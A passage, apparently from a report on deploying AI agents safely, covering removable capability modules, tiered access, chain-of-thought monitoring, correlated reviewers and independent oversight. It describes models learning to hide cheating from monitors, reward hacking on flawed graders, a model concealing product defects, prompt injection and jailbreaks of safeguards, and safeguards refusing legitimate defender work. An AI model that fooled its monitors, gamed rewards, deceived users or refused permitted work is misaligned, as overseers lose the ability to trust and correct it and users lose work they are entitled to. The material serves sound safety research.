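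The second test used a 400-million-parameter model and removed the labels from half the training data. The filtered and LoRA models treated unlabelled text as general, so they still learned the dangerous subjects and scored 0.85 on them. GRAM trained all its modules on the unlabelled text and scored 0.60 with the modules switched off. The researchers think that once a module begins to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

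GRAM's tolerance of missing labels could be its most useful property, because nobody can label a whole training set perfectly. The labels in this test were missing at random, but real labeling mistakes probably follow a pattern, with a classifier repeatedly missing the same kind of paper. Roland and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Larger models

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with proportionally more data for the larger ones. At every size, GRAM and LoRA kept and removed about as much capability as filtering did. The gap between retained and removed subjects widened as the models grew. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger one learns more facts that appear only in specialist papers.

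The evidence for this trend has some weaknesses. The comparison covers only the profile that keeps virology, and the two largest model sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored unusually high on virology, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure.

More importantly, the trend is relative to a baseline that also improves with size. Roland and colleagues caution that bigger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects that were supposed to be removed. A model's usefulness to someone trying to misuse it depends on this absolute ability. A very large model with its virology module off could still perform better on virology than a small model with the module on.

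A five-billion-parameter model is also small compared with frontier models. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Recovering what was removed

Removing a capability offers little protection if an attacker can quickly train it back. Roland and colleagues therefore trained each 800-million-parameter model on 512 passages from a removed subject, about half a million tokens, repeating them up to 200 times and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while retraining reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. Results were similar on the children's stories, where MaxEnt's score on removed topics rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost the level of a model with nothing removed.

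This result is good evidence against relying on unlearning, since even a weak attack defeats it. It is weaker evidence that GRAM would withstand a serious attack, because the test used only half a million tokens, about 1.3% of the text on each subject in the training data, and a serious attacker could collect far more. The researchers expect that an attacker with more data or computing power could partly restore a capability even in a filtered model.

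Anthropic says that bypassing the protection became relatively harder as the models grew. Part of this increase comes from the test's design, because the attacker had the same 512 passages at every model size. Those passages equalled about 22% of the smallest model's training text on a subject, but about 0.2% of the largest model's.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. One reader of Roland and colleagues' forum post asked whether GRAM would stay useful once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that an attacker who pasted a large amount of virology into the prompt would need more computing power, and that a company running the model could notice the pasted material. Such monitoring doesn't help once people can download the weights and run the model privately.

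### Predicting text and doing harm

These tests measured how well a model predicts text, and none included tasks such as finding a flaw in a program or planning an experiment. Models that predict text better usually do better on real tasks, but a developer would want to test the dangerous tasks directly before relying on a switch. The models also hadn't gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and nobody knows whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

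Dangerous and useful skills also overlap, which is a harder problem. Finding a flaw in a web server takes general programming ability, which no developer would remove from a coding model. If a dangerous skill consists largely of useful ones, no method, including filtering, can cleanly separate them.

GRAM also sorts text by subject rather than purpose. Its cybersecurity module was trained on research papers that are useful to both defenders and attackers, so switching it on helps both. Even if GRAM worked perfectly, the developer would still have to decide who should have the module.

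### The same model with different safeguards

AI companies already use tiered access for their deployed models, placing fewer restrictions on vetted users than on the public. They usually do this by changing the safeguards around a model without altering the model's knowledge.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic began shipping one model as two products on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted, went to a vetted group of defenders.

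Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are also a single model, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The public can now use it to find software vulnerabilities. Requests for exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) still go to a weaker Claude model. So do requests about life sciences research and development.

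OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers above standard access. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity and covers penetration testing and exploit development. Part of Red's advantage therefore comes from a different model, whereas Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards.

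For the most sensitive work, Blue is barely different from no special access, while Red allows far more. OpenAI tested how often its models would handle advanced cyber requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95%. The previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, responded to 57.3%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

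Roland and colleagues criticise tiered access as too coarse, because a user gets either everything a model can do or a weaker model across the board. This is only partly true of these products. Fable 5.1 falls back on a weaker model only for flagged requests, and Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so a biologist in the life sciences programme still faces the cyber safeguards. This is close to a set of capability profiles, except that the capabilities are blocked instead of absent. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5.1's safeguards would effectively give someone Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the cyber safeguards, though a search can only rule out the methods tried.

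### What vetted access has achieved

The gains for defenders are substantial. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model available to selected Daybreak Red customers, to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

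The same figures explain why OpenAI doesn't offer the model to everyone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, citing TechCrunch. That is about $1,270 per vulnerability, which many criminal groups could afford.

### Approving the wrong people

Tiered access works only as well as its vetting. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a programme and 1% of them intend to misuse it. A check that catches 95% of those 100 people and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest would let in five attackers and turn away 495 honest applicants. Stricter checks would let in fewer attackers but probably turn away more honest applicants.

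Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its cyber tools, while only about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A short list is easier to check, although each organisation on it may have many employees.

Identity checks reveal little about what a user will do. A genuine security consultant, for example, could attack a former client. OpenAI's rules allow Daybreak users to test only systems that they own or have permission to test, but a model often can't verify that permission, so the company also monitors how people use the tools.

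Attackers can also take over the account of someone who has passed the checks. To make this harder, OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to have a physical security key and disables passwords and text-message codes for their accounts. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber have to come from an approved IP address. An administrator also has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, so taking over any other employee's account wouldn't give an attacker the extra access.

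None of this protects against prompt injection. If a vetted user's agent reads a malicious web page, the instructions on that page reach a model with fewer refusals, and checking the login doesn't help because it is valid. OpenAI forbids using Daybreak in customer-facing products, which would rule it out for the refund agent. That is sensible, because the agent reads email from strangers and doesn't need to write exploits.

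### Who gets access first

Vetting gives a few companies and governments the power to decide whose systems get the best protection. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 50 partners, mostly US companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By late May 2026, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026). Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere lobbied for access, according to VietNamNet's *Thêm 150 tổ chức tại 15 quốc gia được sử dụng*, citing the Financial Times. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries.

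There is a good argument for giving large software suppliers access to the model first. When one of them fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who will never have access themselves. But these updates don't help an organisation whose weaknesses are in its own software, and this approach leaves everyone else dependent on the suppliers' priorities.

Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new models over national security risks (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). The order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join only weeks earlier. Some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to the preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos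 still have access after US order*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). Mythos 5.1 also launched only for US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access.

A defender who builds a security process around such a model therefore needs a fallback. Publishing the admission criteria and allowing appeals would make the decisions fairer, but wouldn't prevent a government from overriding them.

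### Refusing legitimate work

Safeguards triggered by the subject of a request will catch some harmless requests. According to AI News, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who never mention security or biology, so the rate for a security team is probably much higher. Anthropic has since made the cyber safeguards more precise and expects about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool with Fable 5.1.

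One coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards still reduce performance. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Since they are the same model, the safeguards probably account for most of the 5.1-point difference. A weaker model completed the flagged cybersecurity tasks, so the loss was smaller than if Fable had simply refused them.

The shop would run into these restrictions when it tested its own defences. Its staff have to attack the policy gate before each new phase, and penetration testing is one of the tasks that Fable 5.1 redirects. Daybreak Red covers this kind of work but accepts only approved organisations, and a small shop may not qualify. The shop could hire a security firm that has access, but that would cost more and take longer.

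Some security researchers raise a stronger objection, reported by TechCrunch and relayed by The Vanguard USA: the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open-weight models and use them with the safeguards removed. Refusing to help a defender write an exploit prevents very little harm if such a model can already write it. If only the restricted model can, the refusal gives software makers time to fix the flaw before attackers can find it. Developers should review each restriction as open-weight models improve, and drop those that stop only people who follow the rules.

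## Keeping oversight independent of the system it checks

All the safeguards described so far need someone or something to check that they work. At the shop, that could be a clerk who reads a sample of refunds, a program that compares the ledger with the payment provider's statement, or a second language model that reviews the planner's proposals. Each check loses its value if the planner has learned to satisfy it, if it makes the same mistakes as the planner, or if the person in charge of it would rather not find problems.

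A checker is independent in training if its verdicts don't influence how the system learns, in failure if it and the system don't tend to go wrong on the same cases, and in authority if the people under review can't overrule or dismiss it. A checker can have one kind of independence without the others. For example, suppose a shop can't dismiss its auditor, but the auditor checks refunds with the same language model that the shop's planner runs on. The auditor is then independent in authority but not in failure.

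### How a monitor's verdict gets into training

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read those steps and flag problems. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor the company's most advanced model at the time as it worked on programming tasks. The monitor was much better at spotting cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs.

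Developers could also use such a monitor in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They would subtract points from an attempt whenever the monitor found something suspicious in it.

Suppose the shop trains its planner with a reward of 1 point for closing a case immediately and 0.6 for first asking the customer to return the item, because that takes longer. The planner soon learns to request refunds without waiting for the return. The shop then adds a monitor that subtracts 1 point if the chain of thought contains an admission such as "no return scan, but paying closes the case". Skipping the return and admitting it now scores 0, which is less than the 0.6 for asking for the return. But skipping the return with a plausible chain of thought still scores 1, so training favours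 that over both, and the bad refunds continue without the monitor detecting them.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising what a monitor detects can suppress the visible evidence of a behaviour faster than the behaviour itself. Zhou and Tao trained a model several times against the same monitor, changing only the random seed. The typical suspicion score ended at zero every time, yet some of the trained models cheated occasionally and others almost always. Only tests kept out of training revealed the difference.

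### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The obvious remedy is to show graders what the model did but not its chain of thought. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, by OpenAI staff, says the company aims to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, because enough grading pressure would probably make them less useful for monitoring.

OpenAI published the post because it had accidentally broken its own rule. It built a system to search its training runs for the error and found that some graders had been able to read the chain of thought in several released models. Anthropic made a similar mistake. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier one had already affected Opus 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained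 against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Like the refund cap in the planner's prompt, a rule that graders must not read the reasoning holds only if something enforces it. Applying least privilege would mean giving the grading program no access to the chain of thought, and running a scanner like OpenAI's in case someone restores that access by mistake.

OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour). Giving graders the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' results on monitorability tests stayed fairly constant. An outside reviewer mostly agreed, writing in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had caused.

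The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed rare admissions. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time, only 15 attempts in every million would be affected. That is too few to show up in the average scores, but training runs are so large that it might still teach the model to stop mentioning such a wish. The reviewer put the chance of this at perhaps 3%. It would matter mainly because the developer would lose an early warning of a misaligned model. A monitor would probably still notice if the model reasoned about a specific harmful action.

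### Reasoning can become uninformative without a monitor in the reward

A chain of thought can end up revealing little even if the developer keeps every grader away from it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained small models on three kinds of task, each with a deliberately flawed grader.

- In the programming tasks, the grader ran only two tests, and the model could see both. It could pass by writing code that returned the two expected answers and nothing else.
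- In the mathematics tasks, the grader accepted any negative number as correct.
- In the formalisation tasks, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader checked only that the translation compiled, so a statement with no content would pass.

On the mathematics and formalisation tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though it played no part in the reward. The models wrote plausible working with correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made things worse on all three kinds of task. On the programming tasks, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, but then learned to fool the monitor and resumed cheating.

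This is probably because the grader scores only the output, so nothing in training keeps the chain of thought connected to it. However, the experiments made cheating unusually easy to learn. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers gave them hints or examples of how to cheat on two of the three kinds of task.

The evidence from much larger models is mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability at the frontier scales it studied. More recently, The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that, according to safety researchers, GPT-6 Astra seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI has also said monitoring gets harder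 as models become more capable.

These findings can all be true. Reinforcement learning might leave the written reasoning reliable while more capable models need to write less of it. Consistent with this, OpenAI's earlier work found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this takes a monitorability tax.

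### Training for monitorability without a monitor

Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding the model when its chain of thought helps to predict its output. The model attempts the same prompt x several times, producing chains of thought z₁ to zₙ. For an attempt with chain of thought z and output o, the reward is

r = (1/|o|) × [log π(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σ π(o | x, zₖ))],

where π is the probability the model gives to the output and |o| is the output's length. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is, on average, after the chains of thought from all the attempts.

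Suppose the planner attempts one refund case four times and refuses once. If the probability of refusal is 0.9 after that attempt's reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3. The reasoning made refusal three times as likely as average, so it earns a reward. If all four attempts contain the same vague remarks about customer service, refusal is equally likely after each one and the reward is zero.

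This method needs no labelled examples of misconduct and uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. But a chain of thought can predict an output without revealing what the overseer wants to know. For example, it might show that a reply will be long and apologetic, but not whether the refund is proper.

A second paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), used this reward in a separate training stage to repair models whose reasoning had become uninformative. The training concentrated on the least informative chains of thought. It also limited how far the model could change what it does after a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning. One test started with a programming model that had learned to evade a monitor.

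| Model | Attempts that cheated | Cheating the monitor recognised | Non-cheating attempts wrongly flagged | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Repaired without the limit | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| Repaired with the limit | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |

With the limit, the share of attempts with unrecognised cheating fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating, so it became more useful but not reliable.

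Another test, closer to the refund agent, used a customer-service model that had learned to conceal product defects and to keep the concealment out of its reasoning. Before the repair, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor detected 39.5% of those denials. After the repair, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of them, and the monitor detected 93.1% of the denials. Denials that the monitor missed therefore fell from about 34% of the relevant conversations to under 2%.

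The method also helped with models trained to reason more briefly, which developers often do because long chains of thought cost more. This training can remove steps that a monitor needs. On one set of science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length.

Researchers deliberately created the problems in all three of these models, so the results don't establish that the method would repair a fault that arose naturally in a stronger model. A model might also learn to game the reward. In their first paper, Anwar and colleagues told a larger model what the evaluator was looking for. A judge labelled only about 1% of its attempts as deliberate gaming, but the share of chains of thought that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. They argue that repetition earns little because the reward depends on differences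 between attempts. The change in behaviour is still a reason to repeat the test on more capable models.

A ban on training against the chain of thought is still sensible, but these results show that it is not enough. Developers also have to measure monitorability before and after each stage of training, since it can decline without anyone breaking the ban. They can train to improve it, as long as they keep at least one monitor and one set of behavioural tests out of the training. If the shop fine-tunes its planner on old cases, it could set aside 500 of them, including known frauds, and use them only to check the result.

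### When two checkers miss the same cases

Even a monitor that never influenced training can share the system's blind spots. Suppose the shop has two reviewers for refunds, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same bad refund 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each reviewer's miss rate. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 bad refunds, 55 would get past both reviewers instead of 10. When the first reviewer misses a bad refund, the second now misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%.

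This correlation could arise if both reviewers always miss the same bad refunds, about 5.3% of the total, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. A third reviewer of the same kind would then lower the combined miss rate only from 5.5% to about 5.3%, and adding more could not lower it below that. The shop would do better with a different kind of reviewer, even a less accurate one.

| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Both reviewers miss |
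|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10% | 1% |
| Independent mistakes, but less accurate | 30% | 3% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 10% | 5.5% |
| Identical mistakes | 10% | 10% |

Safety engineers call the use of several protective layers defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this idea to alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures are perfectly correlated.

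Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability, collusion between AI systems, or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three of the techniques need few extra resources and fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. These three share almost all their failure conditions, so combining them adds much less protection than combining three techniques that fail under different conditions.

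Two other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. This could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering looks for patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. Collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that became deceptive early in training might evade it. Both techniques fail if a model learns to behave well in training and then behaves differently elsewhere. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI avoids that problem. It is a proposal for systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals, and Dung and Mai expect it to produce much less capable systems for the foreseeable future.

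Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They judged each combination from the literature and didn't measure any correlations, so the comparison is more useful for identifying how two safeguards might fail together than for estimating how often they would.

The shop can measure how correlated its own reviewers' errors are by planting bad refunds in the queue. If each reviewer misses 20 of 200 planted cases, they should have about two misses in common if their errors are independent, and 11 if the correlation is 0.5. To reduce the overlap, the shop can give one reviewer the email and the other only the courier's tracking data, since the same lie can mislead even models from different companies.

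A checker that differs too much from the system it checks can have trouble understanding it. Anwar and colleagues divide a monitor's error into failing to work out from the model's reasoning what it will do, and failing to recognise misconduct even when it has predicted the action correctly. Using a copy of the model as its own monitor removes the first error, since the copy interprets the reasoning exactly as the original does. This could help if the model has learned to write in a hidden code. But a copy is also likely to share the model's bad judgement, and it is the most obvious candidate for collusion. A developer could use a copy to interpret the reasoning and something else to decide whether the action is acceptable.

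### A reviewer model in use

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, provides a deployed example of one model reviewing another. Codex works inside a sandbox and must request approval for actions outside it. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides on these requests instead of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, this changes only the reviewer, so the sandbox keeps the same limits and the agent gains no new permissions.

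*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. The reviewer is separate from the agent because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval request as another obstacle. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer handled the other 720, which would otherwise have gone to a person. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

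In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of the most serious prompt-injection attacks. The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% when it includes deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues thought many of the missed cases weren't serious enough to deny. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. At that rate, 720 harmless requests would produce six or seven denials, so the seven denials in the sample are not evidence that the reviewer stopped anything dangerous.

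These results don't measure whether the reviewer fails independently of the agent. The reviewer sees a dangerous action only after the agent has proposed it, which often means that the agent's own judgement has already failed. If the two models share blind spots, the reviewer will do worse on those cases than on artificial ones that the agent might have handled correctly. The reviewer in the refund example misses 10% of all bad refunds but 55% of those that a partner with correlated errors has missed. OpenAI could estimate how much worse its reviewer does by testing it on dangerous actions that Codex has actually proposed.

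Trębacz and colleagues describe other limits. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect a system of this kind to provide firm guarantees. The reviewer also isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or act within the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

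A reviewer also has to be convenient enough that people leave it switched on. For a different tool, which reviews code, OpenAI chose to miss somewhat more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms. That is reasonable when other checks follow, but riskier if every layer is tuned this way, because all of them then let the subtle problems through.

The shop could use a model like this to help sort the cases that the gate escalates. The model shouldn't replace the clerk on large refunds unless the shop has measured how often the same emails mislead both it and the planner.

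### Who the overseer answers to

Suppose the clerk who reviews large refunds reports to a manager whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly. Even with good evidence and sound judgement, the clerk may learn not to hold up too many refunds. The shop can fix this by having the clerk report to the finance director and by letting whoever audits the ledger choose which cases to examine.

In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that a company can't govern its own AI, just as a football team can't referee its own match. Refereeing, licensing and auditing all require a judge whose authority comes from outside the organization being judged. Sawaf cites a report that OpenAI went ahead with plans for adult content despite warnings from its own safety staff.

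The argument goes too far if taken as a definition. Internal teams sometimes stop things that their company would like to sell, whether or not this counts as governance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage of development, with possible further review by a Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The company also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own standards.

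The argument is stronger if it is about reliability, because OpenAI could have released the model instead, and nobody outside the company could have counted on it not to. Internal oversight is under the most pressure when stopping would be expensive. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that an earlier pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs apply similar standards.

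Sawaf recognises that moving the judgement outside creates a different problem. Regulators who see only published outputs and reports can classify harm after it happens, but can't examine the processes that cause it. For example, when Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's training error, the reviewer at first struggled to assess key claims because the early draft they received lacked crucial information. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions, but still didn't disclose how much reinforcement learning the models had undergone. That figure is commercially sensitive, and the reviewer considered it the most important missing fact.

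The reviewer said the case looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes that the missing information would support OpenAI, but is "absolutely not convincing" to one who assumes that OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade. The reviewer had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, but this independence couldn't make up for the missing data.

An embedded evaluator is one way to combine access with independence. The evaluator works inside the company and sees much of what its staff see, but is employed by an outside organisation.

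| Overseer | What they can examine | How they can lose independence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Training records, unreleased models and the staff who built them | Executives control their pay, promotion and decisions |
| Embedded evaluator | Much the same, if the agreement allows it | The company can end their access or restrict what they publish |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the company provides or the law requires | The company may choose the auditor, pay the fee and set the scope |

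Embedded evaluators are best placed to check a claim such as "no grader read the chain of thought" because they can inspect the training system themselves. Their independence depends mostly on their agreement with the company. An evaluator whom the company can remove at will has a reason to avoid conflict, much as an employee does. A fixed term and a right to report serious findings to a regulator would weaken that incentive. Evaluators who work with the same people for years may also come to share their assumptions, so the evaluators' employer should rotate them.

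An outside auditor is more independent than an internal one but usually has less information. A law that requires audits also has to settle who appoints the auditor, which records the auditor can demand, and what happens after a bad result. Otherwise, the company may still control the findings by setting the terms of the audit. Sawaf points out that financial auditors, drug regulators and bank supervisors already examine the internal workings of the organisations they judge. Confidentiality is therefore a practical problem to manage, not a reason to rule out external oversight of AI.

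Sawaf proposes a judgement layer that connects to an AI system while it runs but stays outside the provider's control, with decisions that others can inspect. But the provider would still operate the computers, so it could disconnect the layer. The design would need the same rule as the shop's gate, that nothing proceeds when the checker is unavailable, and someone outside the provider would have to verify that rule. A layer with deep access to a model would also be a valuable target for attackers, and a faulty one could disrupt every service that depends on it. For decisions that take weeks, such as whether to release a model, an evaluator with access to the records could provide much of the benefit with less risk.

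Shared measurements would make it easier for outsiders to judge AI systems. OpenAI has published data and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results, although some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. It has also proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before their models cross agreed capability limits, the first of which would focus on monitorability. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published capability scores come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body by early 2027. The body could agree on common tests, but if the companies fund it and appoint its leaders, its authority will have the same weakness as an internal team's.

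The refund agent doesn't need an embedded evaluator. The shop could ask its accountant to check a sample of refunds every quarter, with direct access to the ledger and the payment provider's statement. The accountant should choose the sample, because a manager who had approved bad refunds could leave them out.

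## Setting the phases

Once the shop has a gate, a ledger and reviewers who don't answer to the people they check, it has to decide how much the agent may do at first and in what order to allow the rest. A phase can limit at least seven things.

| What the phase limits | Choices at the shop | Why a tight limit helps |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Long-standing customers, or anyone with an order number | Fewer strangers can send hostile emails |
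| Volume | 100 or 2,000 cases a day | A fault repeats fewer times before someone notices |
| Tools | Order lookup only, or refunds and replies too | Whole kinds of harm become impossible |
| Allowed autonomy | A clerk approves every refund, or only large ones | A person can catch a mistake before it takes effect |
| Length of unattended work | Office hours, or nights and weekends too | Someone is there to respond |
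| Reversibility | Store credit that the shop can cancel, or card refunds | Mistakes cost less to correct |
| Capabilities switched on | A model with or without cybersecurity knowledge | An attacker who takes over the agent gains less |

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* bases its controls on capabilities instead of tools, because one GitHub connector lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code, while several search tools do the same job. Its capabilities include business transactions and official communication, which means sending messages, without human review, that formally represent an organisation. The refund agent uses both, so the shop can allow one before the other. Emails are harder to take back than refunds, although refunds look more sensitive because they involve money.

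### Widening one limit at a time

Some limits multiply together, so if the shop doubles the number of daily cases, the refund cap and the time before anyone checks the results, it could lose eight times as much.

Changing several limits at once also makes a failure hard to trace. Suppose that in one week the shop opens the agent to new customers, raises the cap from $50 to $200 and starts running it at night. Improper refunds then rise from one in 500 cases to six in 500. Any of the three changes could be responsible, alone or in combination, which gives seven possible explanations. The shop would probably have to undo all three and start again. If it had made the changes a month apart, a rise just after the second would point to that change, either alone or together with the first. The rise could still have another cause, such as unrelated fraud that began the same week, but the shop would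 know which change to undo first.

A faster method is to test all three changes at once, applying each independently to a random half of the cases. The shop can then estimate each change's effect by comparing the cases that have it with those that don't. This works for common faults, but with 100 cases a day, each of the eight combinations would cover only 12 or 13. The gate would also have to enforce eight sets of limits, which could introduce errors.

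Changing two limits together makes sense when one change offsets the other. For example, the shop could open the agent to new customers while requiring a clerk to approve their refunds. Replacing the language model also counts as a change, even if the limits stay the same, so the shop shouldn't do it in the same week that it raises the cap.

### Rating capability apart from permission

Allowed autonomy is the hardest of these limits to set, because good performance seems to justify more of it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose two ratings for every system, one for what it can do (C1 to C5) and one for what it may do (A1 to A5). They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and designed the ratings for its internal reviews.

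| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) | People's role under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns a result when called | Carries out single tasks when someone asks | Hands on |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Recommends, while people take every action | Instructions on |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that someone has defined | Acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or some other mitigation | Eyes on |
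| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Acts without approval for each step, within fixed constraints | Mind on |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring itself and adapting | Makes its own decisions within policies that people have authorised | Mind off |

The decision procedure works as follows.

1. Reviewers rate the capability of the whole system. This sets a ceiling on allowed autonomy, so a C4 system can have A4 at most.
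2. They ask whether the risk is acceptable at a given level of autonomy, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, who is accountable and what would reduce the harm.
3. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level, down to A1.
4. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation redesigns the system instead of deploying it.

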